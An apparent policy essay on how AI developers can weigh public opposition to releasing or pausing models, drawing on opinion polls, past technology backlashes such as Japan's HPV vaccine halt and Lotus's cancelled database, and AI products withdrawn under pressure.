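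Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulations and had them choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature influenced the choice. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. This gap is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because some people chose a proposal for its other features. But it was about four times the effect of either other feature, and safety-first proposals were more popular in every country, though in China the difference could have been chance.

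In all these questions, the drawbacks of caution are remote. The phrase "slower development" doesn't mention that a respondent would wait longer for a tool she wants. A Politico poll about data centres suggests how much a personal cost can matter. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Support for delaying a model might not fall as steeply, since a delay is very different from a data centre. Still, a poll that leaves out the drawbacks of a delay probably overstates how many people want one.

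### From AI in general to one system

People who dislike AI often like particular uses of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in which only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years. Yet 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, and 17% expected one on mental health and well-being, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The public is therefore likely to react differently to a model for discovering drugs than to one for keeping lonely people company.

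People's general attitudes to AI carry over to some extent to their views on particular uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and a system that kills without human control was the least popular in every country. But across all six uses, the best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial. People who saw more risk in AI were also somewhat more supportive. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that some of these people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. So someone who tells a pollster that AI is risky may not want a particular system delayed or paused.

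None of the questions above is about whether a developer should release a named model. The advocacy group AIPI came closer when it asked about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release (AIPI, 2026), but that question is about who does the testing.

A useful poll would describe the system and offer the choices its developer has. For Wren, an imaginary AI voice that phones older people, the options might be to launch it as planned, launch it only for some users, wait until outsiders have tested it, or never launch it, along with "not sure". Half the respondents, chosen at random, could also read about the downsides of a delay, so the company could see how much that information changed the answers. The company should also find out whether people object to Wren or to the firm selling it, because 74% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust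 in the leaders of AI companies.

The sample has to be large enough to support the decision. In the invented example, 52% of adults still opposed Wren after its trial. With AP-NORC's margin of error, the true figure could be between about 49% and 55%, so the company couldn't be confident that a majority opposed the launch.

### People who worry about AI and use it

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them tell pollsters they fear it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used one every day. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily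 AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

People who use AI may still mean it when they tell pollsters they are worried about it. A freelance illustrator might use an image generator because her competitors do, and still wish that nobody had one. In the Ipsos survey, 57% of people said AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least some people must have given both answers. Someone can benefit from a product and reasonably object to the effects of everyone using it, as drivers do when they complain about traffic.

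High usage is good evidence that a pause would take something away from users. It's weaker evidence that they approve of the system, especially if their employers require them to use it, and it doesn't count as consent from bystanders.

### The public and the people who build AI

A developer whose staff are relaxed about a model may underestimate how worried the public is. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and professionals who work on AI) in 2025. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. The public was also more likely to object to companies training models on copyrighted work without explicit consent (90%, compared with 64% of practitioners).

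Loakman and Lin's sample is small and unrepresentative. They found participants through university mailing lists, Reddit and other social media, and most were European. However, they point to a much larger Pew study with a similar pattern. In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published research on AI. The AI researchers were more optimistic than the general public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy.

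Practitioners may be calmer because they understand the technology better, or because they earn their living from it. Two findings make public ignorance a less likely explanation for the gap. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in other areas of technology and those who didn't. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it. Even among the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey, 51% expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative. A developer can learn from its experts how likely a particular fault is, but asking them doesn't show how concerned the public is.

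### Reach, numbers and intensity

An outcry can be large in reach (how many people have heard about it), numbers (how many people object) or intensity (how much they care). A video attacking a chatbot might get 20 million views, but watching it doesn't mean someone objects to the chatbot, and some viewers will have watched to laugh at the video.

Many people can share a concern without feeling strongly about it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Critics do feel more strongly than supporters, though. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. A company can gauge intensity by the sacrifices people make, such as cancelling a subscription or spending an evening at a hearing.

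Organised campaigns reach many people, but they can also make concern look more widespread than it is. Suppose a company gets 50,000 identical emails about a new model. Each may come from a real person who means it, but the company can't tell how many people saw the same appeal and ignored it. Petitions have the same flaw because they don't record how many people disagree. Campaign groups also commission polls. The samples can be sound, but the group chooses the questions and decides which results to publicise.

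A campaign's complaint may still be true. People with a real grievance usually need an organisation to get a company's attention. The company should treat the 50,000 emails as one argument with many supporters, check whether the argument is right, and use a random survey to estimate how many people agree with it. Forty independent letters describing the same problem may contain more new information than all the emails.

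### Tinder's photo tool

In August 2026, the dating app Tinder paused an AI tool that enhanced users' photos. The company said that more than 90% of people who received an enhanced photo kept it, and that users flagged fewer than 0.5% of the photos. By those numbers, the tool was popular, but some of the complaints were about it lightening people's skin.

An average can hide a fault that affects one group. Suppose Tinder had enhanced a million photos, and users flagged 4,000 of them, or 0.4%. If 50,000 of the photos were of people with dark skin, and users flagged 2,000 of those for lightened skin, the complaint rate for that group would be 4%, ten times the overall rate. These numbers are invented, but Tinder's published percentages don't rule out something similar.

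The 90% is also hard to interpret. Some people may have kept a photo because they liked it, and others because they hadn't looked at it closely. The figure excludes the people who saw the photos while choosing a date, who might have preferred to see an accurate face.

The complaints came from a small share of Tinder's users, so this wasn't mass public concern. Tinder still had a good reason to pause, because the complaints described a specific and insulting fault that engineers could look for. A company that waited for a majority to object would leave a fault like this in place while it affected only a minority.

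### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced pressure in the opposite direction. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

The protest was intense, but OpenAI couldn't tell from the volume of online posts what share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users wanted the old model back. People who preferred GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to post. OpenAI could still reasonably bring the old model back, because offering both would give the people who cared most what they wanted, with little effect on everyone else.

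Intense distress at losing a chatbot shows that people valued it, but it may also reflect emotional dependence, one of the harms that critics of chatbots fear. A developer should find out whether users had become dependent on the model before treating their protest as proof that it was good for them.

The case also shows that the loudest group can change after a release. Before a launch, most of the vocal people are opponents. After a year, users know what they would lose if the system were withdrawn, so they may become the loudest group. A developer that listens only to the loudest group will therefore tend to delay too many new systems and keep too many old ones.

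### A checklist for judging an outcry

1. **Who is objecting?** Count users, employees, experts, campaigners and the general public separately.
2. **What do they want to stop?** They may object to one feature, this system, the company or AI as a whole. Pausing one model is a poor answer to a complaint about all of them.
3. **How many people could have complained?** Divide the complaints by that number, then do the same for each group the system might treat differently.
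4. **Is there a random survey about this system?** Read the exact question and the answers on offer, and find out who paid for it. Look for a second pollster with a similar result.
5. **Did people hear what a delay would cost?** If they didn't, treat support for a delay as an upper estimate.
6. **What have objectors given up?** A cancelled subscription is better evidence of intensity than an angry post.
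7. **Did the complaints arise independently?** Group identical messages together, and check how many people complained before the story reached the news.
8. **Does the concern last?** Unless the possible harm is urgent, ask the same question again a few weeks later.
9. **Does anyone describe a serious harm that nobody has tested for?** If so, investigate it, even if only one person has complained.

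## What happened when earlier technologies were halted after a backlash

Governments and companies have halted several earlier technologies after a public outcry. These cases offer some evidence about whether public objections are right and what happens when a developer gives in to them, which a poll showing majority opposition can't provide. Five well-known cases are a vaccine, genetically modified crops, nuclear power, supersonic airliners and a marketing database. Governments made the decision in every case except the database, whose makers cancelled it themselves.

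### Japan stops recommending a vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer, and vaccinating girls in their early teens can prevent it. Japan began paying for the vaccine in 2010, and 70–80% of girls aged 12 to 16 soon received it. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how that changed. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing maths after her vaccination. Parents formed a victims' committee backed by politicians, doctors and lawyers, and videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread on television and social media.

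In May a government review committee examined the cases and found no sign that the vaccine was to blame. In June Japan's health ministry stopped recommending it anyway, describing the step as temporary. Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan’s current policy*, consider this an understandable precaution. The halt was mild, since the vaccine stayed legal and free, but uptake fell below 1% within a year.

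That December the review committee concluded that the girls' symptoms had nothing to do with the vaccine, and Japan nearly restored the recommendation. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", the victims' committee protested, and officials backed off. This happened repeatedly until Japan resumed the recommendation in April 2022. In the meantime, researchers had compared vaccinated and unvaccinated young women in Nagoya and published their result under the title *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms*.

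Simms, Hanley, Smith and colleagues predicted in *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan* (2020) that the vaccinations lost between 2013 and 2019 would lead to 24,600–27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000–5,700 extra deaths, according to ESMO, a European society of cancer doctors. These deaths are spread over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007, so most of them haven't happened yet. Vaccinating the women who had missed out could have prevented 3,000–3,400 of the deaths if Japan had started in 2020, but it didn't start until 2022.

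The model compares what happened with a scenario in which vaccine uptake in Japan stayed at about 70%. It therefore estimates the harm from the whole crisis, including the alarm that came before the halt. Some parents would have refused the vaccine whatever the government did.

### Countries that kept vaccinating

Denmark and Ireland had similar scares but kept their HPV vaccination programmes going, so they offer the closest thing to a comparison between halting and continuing. Danish newspapers began running critical stories in 2013. In March 2015 a television documentary showed young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill, and the number of negative articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015. *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark* describes a self-perpetuating process, in which reporters covered the fall in uptake and suggested that fear of side effects explained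 it. In Ireland, parents' groups spread their concerns on social media, which the health service didn't yet use, and a documentary followed in December 2015.

Denmark and Ireland both responded with campaigns from 2017 to 2019. Danish health authorities worked with the national cancer society and doctors' association and published the stories of women who had had cervical cancer or its early signs. About three dozen Irish organisations formed an alliance. Irish schools also began sending parents a leaflet in April about vaccinations due in September, because parents had said they needed time to look into the vaccine.

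The table shows the share of girls who had at least one dose, using figures from Ellingson and colleagues. It includes Colombia, which also kept vaccinating.

| Country | Response | Before the scare | Lowest point | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Stopped recommending the vaccine, 2013–2022 | 70–80% | Under 1% | 39% |
| Denmark | Continued, with a campaign from 2017 | About 95% | 47% | 89% |
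| Ireland | Continued, with a campaign from 2017 | Over 85% | 55% | 73% |
| Colombia | Continued, with a slower recovery effort | Over 90% | 6% | 60% |

Denmark kept the vaccine, but by one estimate more than 26,000 girls there still missed it, which could eventually cause up to 180 cancers and 45 deaths. Japan has about 21 times as many people, so the same death rate there would mean about 950 deaths. The estimate for Japan is five or six times that, though the two estimates come from different models.

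Japan's collapse in uptake is harder to blame on the halt because uptake fell almost as far in Colombia, which didn't stop vaccinating. In 2014, more than 500 girls in one small Colombian town fell ill with fainting and shortness of breath, and people suspected the vaccine. Investigators diagnosed mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause. The halt probably affected Japan's recovery more than its collapse. Uptake in Colombia is now well above Japan's, and Denmark and Ireland began to recover years before Japan did.

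The countries differ in other ways that could explain part of this:

- Danish parents had seen about four years of nearly universal vaccination before the bad press began. In Japan the scare came within weeks of the vaccine joining the national programme.
- Ireland vaccinates girls at school. Japanese families have to take their daughters to a clinic, so a parent who does nothing has in effect refused.
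- Japan has no national vaccine register, which makes it harder to find the girls who missed a dose.
- Denmark and Ireland did more than continue. They paid for large campaigns, and nobody knows how they would have fared without them.

The scares were also connected. ESMO reports that Japan's suspension may have damaged the vaccine's reputation in Denmark, Ireland and Colombia, and one of the Irish parents' groups spoke at conferences in Japan and Denmark. If Japan's halt frightened parents abroad, it did more harm than the Japanese figures show and made the scares in other countries harder to handle.

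### Temporary halts that lasted for years

India and Mongolia halted HPV vaccination too. India suspended a trial programme in April 2010, after four girls who had taken part died. A committee of scientists later attributed the deaths to poisoning, drowning and fever. India didn't launch a national programme until February 2026, almost 16 years after the suspension. Mongolia stopped its pilot in September 2012 because of rumours that foreigners were using the vaccine to sterilise girls. Local researchers found no effect on fertility, and the vaccine returned in November 2024. New rumours spread when it returned, including a false claim about aborted foetal tissue. Only 22% of girls had the vaccine at first, rising to 37% by April 2025.

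The three halts lasted roughly 9, 16 and 12 years. Cambridge's moratorium on DNA research also ran past its deadline, but only by months. To restore the recommendation, officials in Japan had to take responsibility for a vaccine that many parents now feared, and each year they could avoid a controversy by waiting. A committee's finding that the vaccine was safe didn't change these incentives. An exit test might have helped, because the ministry would have committed to accepting the committee's finding before it knew what the finding or the press reaction would be.

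Brazil continued its national vaccination programme after girls in two states developed similar symptoms, but the inquiry came much sooner in one state than in the other. In 2014, 11 girls in the state of São Paulo reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs after vaccination. Neurologists and psychiatrists examined them promptly and found that the vaccine hadn't caused the symptoms. All the girls recovered, and uptake in the state held up. Dozens of girls in Acre had similar symptoms that year, but nobody filed an official report until 2018, and the health ministry didn't order an investigation until 2019. Uptake in Acre fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023. The two states differ in many other ways, but they belong to the same national programme, and the comparison is decent evidence for answering a concern quickly.

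### Genetically modified crops

From about 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. Many Europeans feared that GM crops would harm their health or the countryside, and several governments refused to approve more until there were rules for labelling GM food and tracing where it came from. Approvals resumed once those rules existed. The halt therefore had something like a condition for ending it, but that condition was new laws rather than new evidence about safety.

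The evidence has not supported the fear that GM food harms health. People in many countries have eaten it for decades, and researchers haven't found it more dangerous than other food. But someone can accept that a food is safe and still want to know what is in it, so the demand for labels doesn't depend on that fear. The new rules met that demand but didn't make GM crops popular, and most European farmers still don't grow them.

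The largest claims about the harm done by opposing GM crops concern Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. A lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Supporters of the rice blame campaigners and strict regulation for years of needless deaths. Critics reply that the plants weren't ready, because breeders were still working to improve their harvests and get enough of the nutrient into them. Any estimate of the deaths depends heavily on guesses about when the rice would have reached farmers without opposition, how many families would have eaten it, and how many of their children would otherwise have got vitamin capsules. It's also hard to say how much of the delay Europe caused, since its halt didn't apply in the Asian countries where farmers would have grown the rice.

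### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima power station in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. The public had long worried about accidents and radioactive waste, and Slovic had found that people dread nuclear power more than almost any other hazard.

The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate what replaced the lost electricity. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), they conclude that the replacement came mainly from coal and imports, and that the change cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost comes from early deaths among people who breathed polluted air near fossil-fuel power stations.

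The first version of their paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, with deaths making up over 70% of it. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports that version's estimate of extra deaths as 1,100 a year. That estimate may also be too high, since the economists later lowered their estimate of the total cost.

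Fukushima had just shown that the danger was real, so Germans had reason to fear an accident. If they made a mistake, it was overlooking the danger of the alternative. In the 2019 version, Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal were far below $12 billion. The gap must be narrower with the later figures, especially at €3 billion. A voter could accept every number in the paper and still prefer many scattered deaths from smoke to a small chance of having to abandon a city. But few voters considered that choice directly, because nobody can identify a particular person whom the extra coal smoke killed.

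### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

In the early 1960s the United States planned to build an airliner that flew faster than sound. Such an aircraft trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. To find out how much of this noise the public would tolerate, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) sent planes over Oklahoma City eight times a day from February to July 1964, producing 1,253 booms. The agency didn't ask the residents or their elected officials first, according to Slate (2014). The local Chamber of Commerce celebrated the choice with a dinner, since the city depended heavily on aviation. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week.

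*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports on three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 adults. To avoid leading people, the interviewers described the survey as about life in the area. The share who said they couldn't learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely rose from 9% in the first round to 19% in the second and 27% in the last. The share who were seriously annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. The booms got louder over the six months, which Borsky thinks explains most of the increase in annoyance.

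Borsky wrote that the "overwhelming majority" felt they could adapt, which fairly describes 73%. But about 179,000 families lived in the affected area, so the other 27% comes to around 48,000 families in one city.

The figure for a permanent service might well have been higher, because the FAA flew no planes at night and by the last round almost everyone knew that the booms would stop in July. But almost one in five of the people who were annoyed at first had got used to the booms by the end.

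The FAA would have greatly underestimated public annoyance if it had relied on counting complaints. Fewer than 5% of residents ever called its complaints office, or only about one in twelve of the people it had annoyed. Of those interviewed, 70% didn't know where to complain, and only 14% thought complaining had a good chance of achieving anything. A developer facing an online outcry may have the opposite problem and see far more anger than the public as a whole feels.

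Residents were less reliable about damage. More than 40% believed the booms had harmed their homes, but engineers who monitored test houses found no significant damage. Borsky found that people accepted the booms more easily if they thought the airliner was essential, the local booms were unavoidable and their houses were safe. Among people with all three beliefs, 92% could live with the noise, compared with 57% of those with the opposite views. He concluded that a good information campaign could make the booms more acceptable.

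His own figures suggest this was optimistic. Among people who thought the country absolutely needed the airliner, about three-quarters initially agreed that the local booms were necessary. As the booms got louder, that share fell to 55%. Some people probably lost patience with the noise first and then decided it wasn't necessary, and an information campaign would do little to persuade them.

Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, though the noise doesn't fully explain the vote because the airliner's cost was also in dispute. Without it, travellers lost some hours on long flights, which is a much smaller loss than going without a cancer vaccine. A compromise was also available, because a supersonic airliner can slow down over land and confine its sonic booms to the sea, as Concorde did.

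### Lotus cancels its own database

The software company Lotus is the closest match to an AI developer that holds back a system because people object. Lotus and the credit-reporting company Equifax planned to sell *MarketPlace: Households*, a set of compact discs with the names, addresses and marketing details of 120 million Americans. For $695, a new restaurant could have printed address labels for well-off young people living nearby.

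Lotus had expected some concern about privacy, so it tested the idea on focus groups and hired a privacy expert. It left out phone numbers, credit records and people's actual incomes, made it very hard to look up a particular person, and let anyone ask to be removed. By January 1991 more than 30,000 people had asked, according to Garfinkel's *New Privacy Threats*, and some customers were threatening to stop buying 1-2-3, the spreadsheet program that was Lotus's main product. Reason's *Secrets for Sale* describes the 30,000 messages as letters of complaint. Either way, that was about one in every 4,000 people in the database. The campaign was intense, but nobody knows whether most Americans agreed with it.

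Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product on 23 January, two months before its release. *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database* (Forrette, 1991) reproduces their announcement. Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi, still maintained that the product protected privacy, but said that the company "couldn't ignore the high level of consumer concern". He added that explaining the issue to the public would cost too much and that the database wasn't part of Lotus's core business. Lotus also dropped a companion database of seven million businesses, although it had been on sale since October. A company whose main product was under attack would have had much more to lose by cancelling it.

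The objectors were right about the danger, though the product they stopped was only a small part of it. Garfinkel pointed out that other businesses could already buy the same data. Lotus would have made the data cheaper and easier to use, and its product was the one people had heard of. The Los Angeles Times' *Equifax to Stop Renting Mailing Lists to Firms* (1991) reported that Equifax also stopped renting out mailing lists in August 1991, giving up $11.5 million a year. New York's attorney general had been pressing it to stop.

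Nine years later, in 2000, the trade was bigger than before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *For Sale*, companies were selling details of up to 120 million households on the internet, and the details now included phone numbers. For one dollar, a buyer could get the age, income, home value and hobbies of a single man or woman in California. The article also describes how a marketing company in the 1990s used prisoners to type up its consumer surveys, and one of them, a convicted rapist, used a woman's answers to write her a threatening letter.

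Garfinkel had predicted this problem in April 1991, when he wrote that for every product that gets into the news, dozens of databases don't. He wanted Congress to create a data protection board to oversee them all. The campaign against Lotus got one product cancelled, but Americans needed a law to keep their details private.

### When the public was right

In these cases people were most reliable about things they could observe or decide for themselves. Oklahomans knew at least as well as any engineer whether the noise was unbearable. The people who wrote to Lotus knew that they didn't want strangers buying their details. People were least reliable about hidden causes. The Japanese girls really were ill, but their parents couldn't tell why by watching them. Oklahomans who found a crack in the ceiling couldn't tell by looking at it what had caused it.

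One outcry can include both kinds of complaint. Critics in India were wrong about why the four girls had died, but they also questioned whether the organisers had obtained proper consent, which an autopsy can't determine. An AI developer could sort the complaints it receives in the same way. If thousands of parents say that a chatbot keeps their children up at night, the developer should believe them. If they say that it has caused depression, the developer should test the claim, recognising that it may prove true or false.

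### What halting did to trust

Of the five cases, only the HPV ones offer much evidence on whether a halt reassures people, as officials often hope, and it isn't encouraging. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void* reports that after almost nine years without a recommendation, the Japanese public and even health officials had far less confidence in the vaccine than people in other countries. In Denmark, which kept vaccinating, the share of parents who were unsure about the vaccine fell from 38% before the campaign to 14% in 2019, and the share who rejected it fell from 16% to 5%. These figures, from *Vaccination against HPV*, are hard for outsiders to check because they come from a researcher's private communication. Half of the parents who remained unsure still worried about serious side effects.

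A halt could lower trust because parents take it as a sign that officials know of a problem with the vaccine. Public fear may also have caused both the halt and the low confidence. Japan's high uptake before 2013 is evidence that Japanese people hadn't always distrusted this vaccine, but it doesn't show how they would have felt by 2022 if the recommendation had stayed in place.

Another reason not to apply the result directly to AI is that the HPV vaccine was safe, and a halt suggested that it wasn't. If a product has a real fault, a company may well gain trust by halting sales to repair it, and may lose trust by continuing to sell it. The Danish documentary did much of its damage by suggesting that the authorities had been hiding something. A developer that refuses to pause will also seem to be hiding something unless it is open about its evidence.

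### Cases that nobody writes about

These five cases are a poor basis for estimating how often the public is wrong, since all five are famous partly because people still argue about them. When the public fears a product and turns out to be right, the product tends to be remembered as a hazard, so few people would list asbestos as an example of a backlash.

Cases that researchers choose for good reasons can also mislead readers. Ellingson and colleagues wanted to learn how vaccination programmes recover, so they looked for countries where a scare had disrupted uptake. They left out the United Kingdom, which had a scare but no fall in uptake. Anyone who reads only about the countries they included will overestimate how much damage a typical scare does.

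The harm caused by halting a technology is also easier to measure than the harm prevented. Researchers could estimate the deaths from missed vaccinations because they knew how well the vaccine worked. Nobody can estimate how many threatening letters Lotus's customers might have sent, because the product never went on sale. Short pauses that went well are also missing from the record. If a company delays a product for six weeks, fixes a fault and releases it, there may be no dispute to study.

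## AI products withdrawn or delayed under public pressure

AI's failures are better documented than those of older technologies, because researchers and volunteers log them in public databases. Three groups of researchers have used these records to study how organisations drop AI systems. Their work helps explain why Meta removed an unpopular AI feature after three days, while officials in Idaho were still replacing an algorithm nine years after a legal settlement required them to.

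### From complaint to shutdown

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon, including chatbots, hiring software and police tools. Organisations had dropped 24 of them and were still using the other 16. The researchers built a timeline of each dispute from news reports, court papers and other public documents. They found six phases, which can overlap, repeat or come in a different order:

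1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out crime prediction software for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
2. Diagnosis: critics collect evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a planned algorithm would change their care.
3. Dissemination: critics tell a wider audience. Oregon had been testing a tool that predicted child maltreatment for four years, and decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story.
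4. Dialogue: the owner responds. When a woman posted harmful advice she had received from Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity, a vice-president of the charity accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, drops it or leaves it alone, unless a court or legislature decides first. Owners themselves chose to drop most of the 24.
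6. Death: the owner shuts the system down and sometimes makes up for past harm. Most didn't. As far as the researchers could tell, employers who gave up a hiring tool never went back to the applicants it had rejected.

Companies dropped consumer products faster than organisations dropped systems they used on other people. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can post a screenshot the same day, but a patient whose care hours were cut by an algorithm may not know the algorithm exists. When critics had to go to court, the dispute usually took years. In Idaho, patients' lawyers spent 2,000 hours on one case and more than $40,000 on experts.

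The 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. The researchers chose cases from many fields, but only cases with enough public documents to study, so they missed unreported campaigns. They also counted a system as abandoned if one customer dropped it, even if others kept using it. Few owners explained their decisions, so some may have had undisclosed financial reasons.

### How often organisations give up a system

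Chappidi and Singh searched an entire database of AI incidents and controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They found 143 entries whose recorded responses included words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", then removed 52 because the system wasn't AI or its owner hadn't really abandoned it. That left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the database.

Feedback from stakeholders contributed to about half of the 91 cases (48 in the paper's text, 45 in its table). Much of this feedback was anger on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or investigative journalism. But most cases had several causes, so an outcry may have been only one of them. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 and legal concerns to about 40%.

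The 4% is a share of recorded incidents, and in many of them nobody may have asked the owner to withdraw anything, so it doesn't measure how often public pressure works. Chappidi and Singh also excluded systems that owners suspended and later reinstated. The 91 cases therefore omit any product that a company paused, fixed and brought back, which is what supporters of a limited delay recommend.

Owners abandoned 77 of the systems (85%) after deployment. The public rarely hears about systems that companies shelve before release, so this figure doesn't show that objectors do better by waiting for a release. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Many of these had ended before release, usually because of problems such as poor data, high costs or a lack of staff.

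The reason an organisation gives for withdrawing an AI product may not be its real or only one. Critics complained that Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, spread misinformation, but when the university took it offline, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. A company could also credit "user feedback" for a decision it made to save money.

### Quick victories and long disputes

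Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, looked at why some campaigns succeed and others don't. They studied 43 disputes in which people made a specific demand of a particular organisation. Four ended within the year they began:

- Stanford used an algorithm to allocate its first COVID-19 vaccines, and it assigned only seven of 5,000 doses to junior doctors.
- The British government used an algorithm to grade students who couldn't sit their exams.
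- Tessa gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders.
- Lee-Luda, a South Korean chatbot, made demeaning remarks.

In all four, the harm had already happened, people could see who was responsible, and the organisation had a cheap alternative.

Pressure achieved much less in three other disputes. São Paulo's metro defended its facial recognition cameras, Google kept a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that some of its employees opposed, and AI developers ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training. Most of the harm in these cases had not yet happened. The demands also threatened things these organisations valued highly: the metro's investment in security, Google's binding contract and the AI industry's commercial future.

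People who want a developer to hold back a new frontier model are usually in the weaker position, because nobody has been hurt yet and the company may depend on the model for its income. Pi and colleagues suggest that these campaigners may get further by first gathering evidence and pressing for procedural safeguards than by demanding immediate withdrawal.

Organisations often resist even when the harm is real. Pi and colleagues describe how Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. Idaho called the formula behind its home care budgets a trade secret, so patients argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge cuts to their budgets. This led to a settlement in 2017, which the state still hadn't fully carried out in 2026, 14 years after the dispute began.

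The explanation fits the seven cases well, but the researchers developed it from those cases and haven't tested it on new ones. They also drew some of the cases from Johnson and colleagues' collection, so the two studies aren't independent. Both groups meant their work to help people challenge AI systems, and neither examined how often a campaign ended a system that did more good than harm.

### Six products under pressure

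Six well-known cases show what a public outcry can change. The pressure came mainly from users, experts and campaigners, so these cases are better evidence of how organisations respond to loud criticism than of how they respond to concern shared by most of the public.

| Product | Main complaint | Time to first response | What changed | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instagram tagging, 2026 | Strangers could put people in AI images without asking | 3 days after launch | Meta removed the feature | Not so far |
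| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Saved screenshots could expose private information | 18 days after the announcement | Microsoft added safeguards, then delayed the launch | Yes, about 10 months after the delay |
| Amazon Rekognition for police, 2020 | Wrongful arrests and mass surveillance | About 2 years after campaigners first objected | Amazon suspended police use for a year | No, Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021 |
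| Apple's photo scanning, 2021 | Governments could misuse it to search phones | About 4 weeks after the announcement | Apple delayed the plan, then cancelled it | No |
| UK exam grading algorithm, 2020 | Students got unfairly low grades | 4 days after A-level results | The government used teachers' grades | No |
| xAI's Grok image tool, 2026 | People made sexualised images of real women and children | About a week after the outcry began | xAI restricted the tool in stages | xAI never fully withdrew it |

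### Meta removes a feature but keeps the model

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, a model that makes and edits pictures. One feature let users put any adult with a public Instagram account in an invented image by tagging the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that people had to opt out if they didn't want this, and that Meta didn't tell them when someone used their likeness. Meta pointed out that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people.

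The campaign group Public Citizen called Meta's AI image feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out and called the feature "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). Meta removed the feature on 10 July. In a note added to its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta wrote that the feature had "missed the mark".

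An actors' union's objections don't establish what the public thinks, but Meta could see the problem without a poll. The people in the pictures were bystanders who hadn't agreed to anything, and the argument from consent applies best to complaints like theirs. Meta also went further than some critics had asked. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, objected to anything short of a clear opt-in, and the talent agency CAA wanted people to give documented consent. Meta could have kept the feature for people who volunteered, such as friends who enjoy putting each other in silly pictures.

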